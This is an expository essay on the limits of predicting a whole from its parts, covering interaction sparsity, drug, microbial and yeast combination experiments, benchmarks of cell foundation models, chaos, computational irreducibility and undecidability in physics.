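The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam stated the counting argument in terms of information. Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, asks how long a complete record of a system's behaviour would have to be. Suppose it takes I_C bits to specify the conditions (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and I_A bits to specify the response. There are then 2^(I_C) possible conditions, and the record must give a response for each, so its length in bits is

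I_S = I_A × 2^(I_C)

The simplest drug trial has one yes-or-no condition, whether the patient was treated, and one yes-or-no response, whether the patient was cured. A table of its results takes two bits, one for each situation. Pavlov's experiments on dogs had three yes-or-no conditions: whether the dog had previously heard the bell with food, whether the bell was ringing now, and whether food was present. These make eight situations, so the table takes eight bits. A written sentence of about 200 letters carries roughly 200 bits, so a table of one person's responses to every such sentence would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in a thousand suns.

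Bar-Yam notes that the formula is well known as the size of a truth table, which lists an output for every input. He uses it to argue against research that records how a system responds to conditions without looking inside it or relying on theory. His main examples are behaviourist psychology, drug trials and the testing of finished machines. He concludes that complex systems need theory more than simple ones do, because nobody will ever observe more than a small fraction of their possible conditions. Many people hold the opposite view, that theory suits simple physical systems and complex ones call for plain observation.

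The theorem assumes that any response might follow any condition. Knowing a million entries of the table therefore doesn't help predict the next one, and describing the system in effect takes the whole table. But Bar-Yam estimates from thermodynamics that a complete physical description of a human being takes at most about 10³¹ bits, far fewer than 10⁶⁰. A person's responses must therefore depend on one another, and a description shorter than the full table must exist. His proof doesn't provide a way to find it, and a description of 10³¹ bits would still be far too long to be useful.

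Bar-Yam's example of computer chips supports taking things apart. By his formula, no one could adequately test a chip with more than 200 bits of input from the outside, and Intel released processors with errors in the 1990s after extensive testing. Engineers responded by designing chips as modules, so that they could test each module and the connections separately. Ten modules with 20 on-off inputs each need about ten million tests, whereas 200 inputs taken together need about 10⁶⁰. Bar-Yam adds that other systems are harder to divide in this way. His theorem is a strong argument against testing a complex system only from the outside, but it counts against reductionist analysis only if the interactions follow no pattern and someone has to measure them all.

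### If most interactions are absent

The best reply to the counting argument is that interaction effects follow a pattern, because most of them are zero. If 20 parts, each either present or absent, interact only in pairs, 211 measurements are enough to predict the other million or so combinations.

Physics gives reasons to expect this. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that the energy functions physicists use typically have terms of only second to fourth order. Because things directly affect only their neighbours, the number of terms grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of exponentially. In their example, a microphone records air pressure at n successive moments. A model that allows every pair of moments to interact needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for a thousand moments. If only neighbouring moments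 interact, the model needs 2,000, and if the same rule also holds throughout the recording, it needs 3.

Lin and colleagues also warn that if an investigator cannot observe some of the variables, or observes only mixtures of them, the interactions among what is left will generally be complicated. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises the related objection that the functions we should care about are those that recognise objects such as dogs from pixels, and that these need not be simple just because the underlying physics is. It notes that much of human vision relies on higher-order statistics.

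Even weak interactions can make a model that only adds up the parts badly wrong, if there are many of them and they don't mostly cancel. Suppose each of 20 parts has an effect of 5, for a total of 100, and each of the 1,140 possible groups of three parts has an interaction effect of size 0.1. If the interactions are all positive, they add 114, more than the parts do. If their signs are random, they typically change the total by about 3.

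When only a few interactions exist, an investigator can find them without knowing in advance which parts interact. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if n parts have s non-zero interactions involving at most d parts each, the number of tests needed grows only as s × d × log(n/d). For 40 parts with 50 interactions of up to three parts, this expression is about 560, and the number of tests is some constant multiple of that, compared with 1.1 trillion possible combinations of parts. The method resembles pooled blood testing. With every part switched on, the output is the sum of all the interactions. When a group of parts is switched off, the output drops by the sum of the interactions that involve any part in that group. If the output does not drop, the investigator rules out all of those interactions at once; otherwise,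 the investigator splits them into smaller sets and tests again.

This guarantee requires exact readings and no set of interactions that adds up to zero. The two pumps break the second condition. Switching off pump A changes nothing, because its own effect of +10 cancels the −10 it shares with pump B, so the method could conclude that only B has an effect. Recording which pumps have failed, instead of which are working, would solve this, but the same change would complicate the description of the three-key lock. A machine with both backups and locks may not look sparse under either description.

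A simply built system can also look complicated from outside. For example, a hall light might have 20 switches, where flipping any one of them changes the light from on to off or from off to on. An engineer can build the control from 19 identical units that each combine two signals, and check them all with 76 tests. Someone who could only flip the switches and watch the light would find, using the interaction formula, that all 1,048,575 possible groups of switches have non-zero effects or interactions. The 20-way interaction would be −524,288, even though the output is always 0 or 1.

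Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from small functions with few inputs each. Yet learning such a function from its inputs and outputs alone can be infeasible if, as cryptographers assume, some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Learning becomes possible with separate data on each small function. This is a good argument for examining a system's parts when one can. It also means that having few, simple components does not guarantee few interactions.

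Researchers therefore have to find out how sparse the interactions are in each kind of system. Some of the clearest figures come from software engineering. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports on the agency's studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004. One or two factors caused most of the failures, and all or nearly all involved six or fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, a single value caused about 40 per cent of the failures, two values together caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 per cent in total.

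Testers can exploit this. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn considers a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible inputs. A set of 33 well-chosen tests includes every setting of any three switches, and 85 tests include every setting of any four. So few tests are enough because each one covers a setting of all 5,984 groups of three switches. These tests can reveal that a combination causes a failure, but they do not measure the size of an interaction. Failures that need many conditions at once are the hardest to find, so records of failures may undercount them. However, NIST cites several studies in which tests of four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing did.

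People design software partly so that they can understand it, but living things did not evolve to be understood. Still, there is some evidence of sparsity in living things too. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* describes proteins as having a small set of strongly coupled amino acids surrounded by a majority with weaker, more local couplings.

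## How well do measurements of parts predict combinations in experiments?

Several laboratories have measured parts one or two at a time, predicted what larger combinations would do, and then made the combinations to check. The parts were drugs, bacteria, genes and the amino acids of proteins. Every test needs a baseline rule for what the combination would do if its parts did not interact, and the choice of rule affects the result.

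Suppose a yeast strain without gene A grows at 80 per cent of the normal rate and a strain without gene B at 50 per cent. If the losses add, a double mutant, which lacks both genes, should grow at 30 per cent. If losing B halves the remaining growth, the double mutant should grow at 40 per cent. Geneticists who study growth often use the second rule, as do many pharmacologists, who call it Bliss independence. The two rules differ only in scale, because multiplying growth rates is the same as adding their logarithms. A double mutant that grows at 40 per cent therefore shows no interaction on a logarithmic scale, but an interaction of +10 percentage points on an ordinary one.

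### From pairs to threes and fours

Some of the most successful predictions concern drugs. In *Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs* (2016), Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues gave human lung cancer cells three chemotherapy drugs (doxorubicin, taxol and cisplatin) at eight doses each, in every combination, and measured how many cells survived. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The Bliss rule scored 0.16, 0.70 and 0.83 on the three pairs of drugs. It did badly partly because taxol tends to keep cells out of the stage of the cell cycle in which the other two drugs work best.

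Zimmer and colleagues kept the multiplication but corrected the doses. In their model, one drug can change the effective dose of another:

effective dose of drug 1 = D₁ / (1 + a × x/(1 + x))

Here D₁ is the true dose of drug 1, x is the effective dose of drug 2 as a multiple of the dose that kills half the cells, and a is a number fitted to data on the pair. Suppose a is 2, drug 1 has no effect on drug 2, and each drug alone would kill half the cells at the dose given. Drug 2 then halves the effective dose of drug 1. If half a dose of drug 1 leaves 80 per cent of the cells alive, the model predicts that 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5) survive both drugs, whereas the Bliss rule predicts 25 per cent. One known mechanism of this kind occurs in bacteria, where salicylate switches on a pump that expels other drugs from the cell. In the fitted model, salicylate can cut the effective dose of the antibiotic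 ofloxacin about eightfold.

The model scored 0.86 to 0.91 on the pairs of cancer drugs, but it had been fitted to those pairs. It scored 0.82 on the three-drug combinations, which the researchers predicted from the pairs. On published data for six triples and two quadruples of antibiotics, it scored between 0.85 and 0.93, including on one triple where the Bliss rule scored about 0. Testing ten drugs at eight doses in every combination would take about a billion experiments, while the model needs only about ten measurements for each of the 45 pairs. *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* (Katzir, Cokol and colleagues, 2019) later extended the method to combinations of more than four drugs.

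Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) tested a cruder kind of prediction, about which species survive, in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*. They grew eight species of soil bacteria in pairs, trios and larger groups, diluting each mixture 1,500-fold into fresh food every two days for five rounds. They predicted that a species would survive in a group if it could coexist, in pairs, with every other survivor. This rule predicted survival in the trios with about 90 per cent accuracy.

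That figure needs a comparison, because most species survived anyway. The paper's supplement lists all 56 possible trios, of which 53 had a single reproducible outcome. In those trios, 114 of the 159 competitors survived, so guessing that every species would survive would have been right 72 per cent of the time. Results from pairs still add a good deal of information, and more than measurements of each species grown alone. Fast growers tended to win, but even when one species in a pair grew much faster, the two were about as likely to coexist as not.

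Results from pairs of species have also predicted the make-up of trios in less artificial conditions. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* reports that results from pairs, but not from single species, predicted the make-up of 20 three-species communities in the guts of worms. In *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021) followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. The make-up of the communities usually changed as the bacteria evolved, but the changes in trios were consistent with those in pairs.

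### Larger communities

For groups of seven or eight species, Friedman and colleagues needed the outcomes of trios as well as pairs to reach similar accuracy. A 2021 review, *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology*, likewise says the rule predicts well in small communities but less well as they grow.

Under the rule, two species cannot both survive in a community if one drives out the other when the two are grown alone. Other communities break this rule. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) cites stable laboratory communities in which as many as 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs fail to coexist when grown by themselves.

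The obvious suspect is a higher-order interaction, in which a third species changes how two others affect each other. But it isn't needed, as a small example shows. Let each of three species reach an abundance of 1 when alone, and let their abundances settle at

A = 1 − 0.5C

B = 1 − 1.2A

C = 1

Without C, species A reaches 1 and B would settle at −0.2, so B dies out. With C present, A falls to 0.5 and B survives at 0.4. Each term involves only two species, and someone who knew the interaction strengths, 0.5 and 1.2, could predict this outcome exactly, but someone who knew only which species survived in each pair would wrongly predict that B dies out.

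This suggests measuring how strongly species interact instead of just recording which ones win. Friedman and colleagues fitted a model with these strengths, the many-species version of the hare and lynx equations, to their data on single species and pairs, but it predicted survival no better than the simple rule. Measurement error may be part of the reason. In a large community, one species affects another both directly and through chains of other species. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi find in simulations that once there are enough strong competitors, longer chains can matter more than shorter ones. The direct effect of one species on another is then almost uncorrelated with its net effect in the community.

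Their calculations also show how quickly errors grow. The condition number, a standard quantity, measures how much a calculation can amplify small errors in its inputs, with 1 as the best case. If the measurements of interaction strength are off by about 10 per cent, about half of the predicted sets of surviving species are right when the condition number is 5, and only about 15 per cent are right when it is 20. These figures come from models with mostly random interactions, and real communities may be more orderly. They still show that the surviving species can be impossible to predict from any realistic set of pairwise measurements, even when all the interactions are pairwise.

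### Double and triple gene deletions in yeast

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested nearly all of these pairs in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They made about 23 million strains with two genes deleted or impaired, including more than one strain for some pairs. About 550,000 strains grew worse than expected from the two single mutations, and about 350,000 grew better, so roughly 4 per cent of the tests showed an interaction.

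Genes whose proteins work together in the same complex or pathway tend to have these interactions with the same partners. Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes with similar partners and recovered complexes and pathways. These combined into larger processes and then into compartments of the cell, a hierarchy much like those Simon described.

Testing the triples was harder because there are about 36 billion of them. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) combined selected pairs of mutations with about 1,200 others to make 195,666 triple mutants, and measured their growth by colony size. They looked only for strains that grew worse than the single effects and pairwise interactions together would predict, and found 3,196, or 1.6 per cent. About two thirds of these triple interactions overlapped with a pairwise interaction and made it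 worse. The test had an estimated false negative rate of about 40 per cent and an estimated false positive rate of about 20 per cent.

After adjusting for how they had selected the pairs, Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of pairs and 1 per cent of triples interact harmfully, with the three-way interactions about a quarter weaker. Three-way interactions still matter when many genes are deleted, because the number of triples grows faster than the number of pairs. If these rates held for any set of genes, a strain with five deletions would have an expected 0.3 pairwise interactions and 0.1 three-way ones. At 11 deletions the two numbers would be equal, and at 100 there would be about 150 pairwise interactions and 1,600 three-way ones. Across the whole genome, Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that three-way interactions are about a hundred times as numerous as pairwise ones.

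Some traits depend on even larger groups. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait in Yeast*, traced an unusual colony shape to a combination of variants at five places in the genome. At each place they found a gene whose deletion made the shape disappear. Adding the variants singly or in pairs to an ordinary strain would not reveal their role in the trait.

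### Interactions that depend on the scale

The yeast figures also depend on a choice that is easy to overlook. Geneticists who use the product rule for pairs still have to decide how to extend it to triples. Let f stand for the growth of a mutant relative to normal. Kuzmin and colleagues start with the product of the three single effects and add each pair's deviation from the product rule, scaled by the effect of the third gene. This gives an expected growth of

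f(AB)f(C) + f(AC)f(B) + f(BC)f(A) − 2f(A)f(B)f(C)

One can also multiply and divide throughout, which is what addition on a logarithmic scale amounts to:

f(AB)f(AC)f(BC) / [f(A)f(B)f(C)]

Suppose each single deletion is harmless and any two together halve growth. For the triple mutant, the first formula predicts a growth of −0.5, which is impossible, and the second predicts 0.125. If the mutant actually grows at 0.1, it has a large positive interaction by the first formula and a slight negative one by the second. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* calls the measure based on the first formula "chimeric" and compares it with the second on 189,340 yeast triples.

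Zimmer and colleagues tried the same two formulas on their three cancer drugs before introducing effective doses. The first scored 0.6 and the second did poorly. In both fields, algebra cannot determine which formula fits the system, so investigators have to find out, and the interactions left over depend on which formula it is.

Measuring instruments and the parts themselves can also create apparent interactions, because readings often level off at the top and bottom of their range. Suppose a protein's activity follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a hidden score such as the protein's stability, and each of three mutations lowers s by 3.

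| Mutations | Hidden score s | Measured activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.01 |

The mutations do not interact in their effect on s, but on the measured scale the formulas from the previous section give a pairwise interaction of −0.36 and a three-way interaction of +0.86. The three-way interaction is almost as large as the full range of the measurement.

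Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that many reports of complicated interactions within proteins arose in this way. They reanalysed 20 experiments in which researchers made many combinations of amino acid changes in a protein and measured how well each version worked. Their model adds up the effects of single amino acids and pairs, then passes the total through an S-shaped curve with adjustable upper and lower limits. The model explained a median of 96 per cent of the variation, and more than 92 per cent in every experiment. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can do little to mask real interactions.

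Park and colleagues found that measuring every effect from one natural starting sequence is a second source of false complexity. For example, a protein might have two sites, each holding amino acid A or B, and work only with B at both. From AA, neither single change has any effect, so the single effects explain none of the differences among the four versions. From BB, either change destroys the protein's function, and the single effects explain two thirds of the differences. Park and colleagues avoid this dependence on the starting sequence by measuring each effect from the average of all versions, which also reduces the errors that build up in high-order formulas.

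The remaining higher-order interactions strongly affect only a tiny fraction of the protein versions. The percentage of variation explained is an average over all versions, so it reveals little about these exceptions. Yeast geneticists, by contrast, set out to count exceptions. Because these are different questions, a finding that 96 per cent of variation is simple need not contradict a finding of a hundred million three-way interactions.

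Some of the difference between the systems is real, though. A pharmacologist sets the dose of each drug, and the dose stays roughly constant. In a bacterial mixture, an experimenter can set only the starting abundance of each species. After that, the species affect each other's abundances, so the effects of a single interaction can spread through the whole community. The drug and protein models also each include a curve suited to the system, whereas no similar correction has yet made measurements of pairs sufficient to predict bacterial survival in large groups.

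### Learned models against simple addition

A model trained on enough data might learn to predict interactions that simple baselines miss. Biologists have built foundation models of cells for tasks like this. These large neural networks are first trained on gene activity in millions of single cells, then adapted to particular problems, such as predicting the effects of changing a gene's activity.

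Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. The data came from human cancer cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on all the single changes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other half. They did this for five different random splits and scored the predictions on the 1,000 most active genes.

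The additive baseline used only the effects of single changes and added them on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the activity of some third gene, and raising gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase when both are raised. Adding the two increases on an ordinary scale would predict only a fourfold increase. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though their training data included 62 pairs.

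Adding the single effects cannot predict interactions. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, 5,035 (about 4 per cent) differed detectably from the sum. This count treats a gene that responds to neither change as additive, which makes addition look more accurate. No network found these interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The baseline finds some because its prediction is far from the sum whenever the single effects are large, and the true result often lies between no change and the sum. The networks rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction whichever genes had been changed.

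Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also suggest that earlier papers reported better results because some of their comparisons were with methods that were easy to beat. These included one never designed for the task and a linear model apparently set up so that it predicted no change for any new gene. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), which introduced one of the networks in the test, compared that network's predictions for single genes with those of an older network, a no-change baseline and a model that spread effects along an inferred network of genes. In later tests on genes that had not been changed in the training data, none of the networks consistently beat the average of the changes already measured or a simple linear model.

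Other groups have since found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning methods. *Systema* (2025) finds that simple averages performed comparably to three established networks in ten datasets. For a pair of genes, its baseline averages the two single-gene results, which predicts a change half as large as adding the two effects would. Since averaging and adding both compete well with the networks, the fact that adding beats them is weak evidence that the effects really add.

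*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models outperform simple linear baselines. They showed no advantage in a large number of benchmarks, but some newer benchmarks identify measures on which they do better. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar lack of advantage for deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. Better training data may help more than a larger network. In tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model first trained on gene-changing experiments in another type of cell consistently beat all other methods on unseen genes.

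### Systems with thousands of parts

Most of these experiments combined only a small fraction of the parts in the systems they are about. Friedman and colleagues combined at most eight species. Kuzmin and colleagues tested about one in 180,000 of the possible yeast triples, and nobody has tested larger groups systematically. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's description of a protein stability study. That study did not capture interactions among three or more mutations. An interaction that needs ten particular parts could be common in such systems and never appear in any of these tests.

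The choice of parts and conditions also limits how far the results extend. The soil bacteria all had to grow on the same two food sources, and the yeast on the same laboratory medium. All the cells in the test of foundation models came from two laboratory cell lines. These experiments would not have detected an interaction that appears only when food is short or the temperature rises.

Another limitation of the gene experiments is that each began with a complete working cell and changed one, two or three of its thousands of genes, rather than assembling anything from isolated parts. The effects of small changes to a working system may add up even if those of large changes would not, just as most curves look straight over a short enough distance. The accuracy of adding effects when a few genes in a normal cell are changed is therefore poor evidence about a cell in which hundreds of genes differ.

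Estimates by Kuzmin and colleagues suggest that a yeast cell needs far more of its genes than adding up the results of single-gene deletions would predict. Only about 20 per cent of the genes are essential when deleted one at a time. Once pairwise interactions are taken into account, the smallest workable genome needs more than 70 per cent of the genes. With three-way interactions as well, Kuzmin and colleagues expect that a cell without a serious growth defect may need almost all of them.

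## Can a whole be unpredictable when every part is known?

The failed predictions about bacteria and yeast resulted largely from interactions that researchers had not measured or had measured too roughly. Better experiments could in principle fix that. But even someone who knew every part and exactly how the parts combine would still have to measure the system's starting state and carry out the calculation. Mathematicians have proved that, for some questions, no method of calculation works in every case.

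### Chaos and the prediction horizon

One simple system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then doubles it and drops the whole-number part at each step. It has a single state variable and a rule that anyone can apply exactly. From a start of 0.3, the first four values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.301, they are 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816, which are still close. After eight steps, the first sequence is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.056.

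In a chaotic system like this one, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Chaos doesn't need many parts, though it may become likelier as a system gains them. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give a formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the error in the measured starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny error grows. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurement then extends the forecast by only ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days.

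The formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In turbulent fluids small errors grow faster than large ones. *Predictability in the large* finds that the growth rate is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the size of the error, although its numerical support comes from simplified models of turbulence. If dδ/dt = c/δ for some constant c, the horizon is

T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/(2c)

This never exceeds Δ²/(2c), however small δ₀ is. The table compares the two kinds of growth, with c chosen so that the maximum is ten days.

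| Starting error as a share of the acceptable error | Horizon if errors double every two days | Horizon under the turbulence law |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 days | 7.5 days |
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 9.9 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 10.0 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days | 10.0 days |

Where the turbulence law holds, better instruments offer almost no further benefit once a forecaster has reduced the starting error to a tenth of the acceptable error.

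Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

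Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit. They adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, so that its forecast better matched the weather that actually followed. This reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent over 732 starting times in 2020, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. However, GraphCast works on a coarse grid that leaves out the small-scale motions where errors are thought to grow fastest. The adjusted starting states may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast, since they improved the forecasts of a second network, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent.

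A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this second doubt. Vonich and Hakim kept the starting state the same and slightly changed GraphCast's weights instead, and the forecasts improved about as much. So a good fit in hindsight does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. The 30-day forecasts show that suitable starting states exist for this model, but no one yet knows how to find them before the weather happens.

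### Computational irreducibility

The doubling rule is easy to predict if the starting value is known exactly. In binary notation, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first. To find the value after a million steps, one can skip the first million digits and read off the rest. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no such shortcut. He notes that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating each step. If the system is computationally irreducible, no other method is faster.

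Wolfram studied one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Based on numerical experiments, Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated-looking rules are irreducible. Wolfram Science, the online edition of his book, extends the suspicion to human thought, and others use the idea to argue that neural networks cannot be explained.

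Proof of irreducibility is much rarer. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld knew of only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, that anyone had proved irreducible. Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for all computation. This argument requires a row of unlimited length and covers only the worst case, so some starting rows can still be easy to predict. For example, a row of all zeros stays that way forever.

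Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether coarse-graining could make such systems predictable. They grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a rule that the blocks' summary values would follow. One example is rule 146, which produces rows that look random. They used blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. These summaries follow the much simpler rule 128, under which a block stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. This works because rule 146 produces three 1s in a row only where there were five in the previous row, so every unbroken run of 1s loses a cell from each end at each step. A run of 30 disappears after 15 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains.

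Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained description for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, each with its three symmetric versions. They could not tell whether these failures had a deep cause or whether a larger search would have succeeded. Rule 154 behaves simply, so a rule they failed to coarse-grain isn't necessarily complex.

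A coarse-grained description can be as complicated as the original, so the figure of 240 is easy to misread. For rule 110, the only easy description found amounts to the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. This is a correct prediction about an irreducible system, but it gives very little information about what the row will do. *Prediction* (2010) therefore goes too far in describing rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable once coarse-grained.

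Israeli and Goldenfeld's main point, that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, still holds. They prove it by running rules 110 and 128 side by side as one system. Nobody can predict the whole system without simulating every step, but anyone who ignores the rule 110 half can easily predict the rule 128 half. The example is contrived, and investigators have to find out case by case whether a natural system has useful predictable aspects.

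### Undecidable properties of infinite systems

One can get the answer for an irreducible system by waiting, but for some questions even waiting may not give an answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Running a program answers the question if it stops, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one or never. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers every case correctly.

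Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook, Álvaro Perales and Michael Nielsen extended this to magnets in *More Really is Different* (2008), named after Anderson's essay. They considered an infinite square grid of tiny magnets, or spins, and chose the interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement records the steps of a computation. Large-scale properties of the grid, such as its overall magnetisation, then depend on what the computation eventually does. A general method for deriving these properties from the interactions would solve undecidable problems about computation, so no such method exists.

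In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a similar result for quantum materials. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a material's lowest-energy state and the next one up, and it largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures. They built models in which the presence of a gap depends on whether a given program stops, so no procedure can determine for every such model whether it has a gap. For some models, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from two-dimensional sheets to chains.

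All these theorems are about infinite systems, while real samples are finite. For a finite grid of spins, a computer can in principle try every arrangement, and for a finite quantum material it can calculate the gap. Physicists regularly use an infinite system as a stand-in for a large finite one, as Anderson pointed out for sharp changes of state. The theorems limit the reverse step, from finite samples to the infinite system. No general method can calculate a size beyond which finite samples reliably show the infinite system's answer, because one could then study a sample of that size and decide a question the theorems prove undecidable.

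The models are also specially built and atypical. Cubitt and colleagues did not show that the gap is undecidable in any ordinary material, and physicists have calculated the gap for many models.

Gu and colleagues took their theorem to strengthen Anderson's case, and claimed that standard notions of reductionism cannot hold in general for these lattices. The theorem counts against the most ambitious form of epistemic reduction, in which anyone who knew the interactions could deduce every large-scale fact. But it gives no advantage to a higher-level science, because a large-scale law that gave the magnetisation of every such lattice would itself be a method of calculation, which the theorem rules out. It also doesn't affect ontological reduction, since the interactions still determine the lowest-energy arrangement.

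### Hard problems in finite systems

For finite systems, the obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation. In a spin glass, some neighbouring spins tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions, in a random pattern. If three of the four links around a square favour alignment and the fourth favours opposition, no arrangement can satisfy all four. Finding the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest total energy, by checking every arrangement would mean comparing about 10³⁰ of them for 100 spins.

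Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the exact ground state of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether some arrangement of the spins has an energy below a given value, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can quickly solve. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for any NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

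The difficulty of finding a spin system's ground state, its lowest-energy arrangement, depends on more than the number of spins. According to *Optimizing glassy p-spin models* (2010), efficient methods can find the exact ground state on a flat grid if the spins interact in pairs. The problem is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and also on a flat grid if the spins interact in threes. A higher-order interaction can therefore make a system harder to calculate even when the investigator knows the interaction's exact strength.

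Barahona's theorem rules out a fast method only if P and NP differ, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96 per cent, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved a related conjecture about algebraic calculations. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case work needed for a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some stronger estimates of difficulty had relied on that hypothesis.

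Zhang and Kamenev (2025), in *Computational complexity of three-dimensional Ising spin glass*, cite a proof that the computational work for a spin glass with N spins grows at least as fast as 2 to the power N^(2/3) if the hypothesis is true. Because the hypothesis has been refuted, the proof no longer establishes that lower bound. The refutation changes little in practice, because the new algorithm helps only on enormous problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, far more than any computer could store.

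Typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. Zhang and Kamenev used a quantum annealer, a machine whose circuits settle towards low-energy states, on spin glasses of up to 5,627 spins. For typical random patterns, it found what were very probably the exact ground states, and the work doubled with roughly every thousand spins added. This growth is still exponential, but so slow that 5,627 spins take only about 50 times the work of a very small system. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about.

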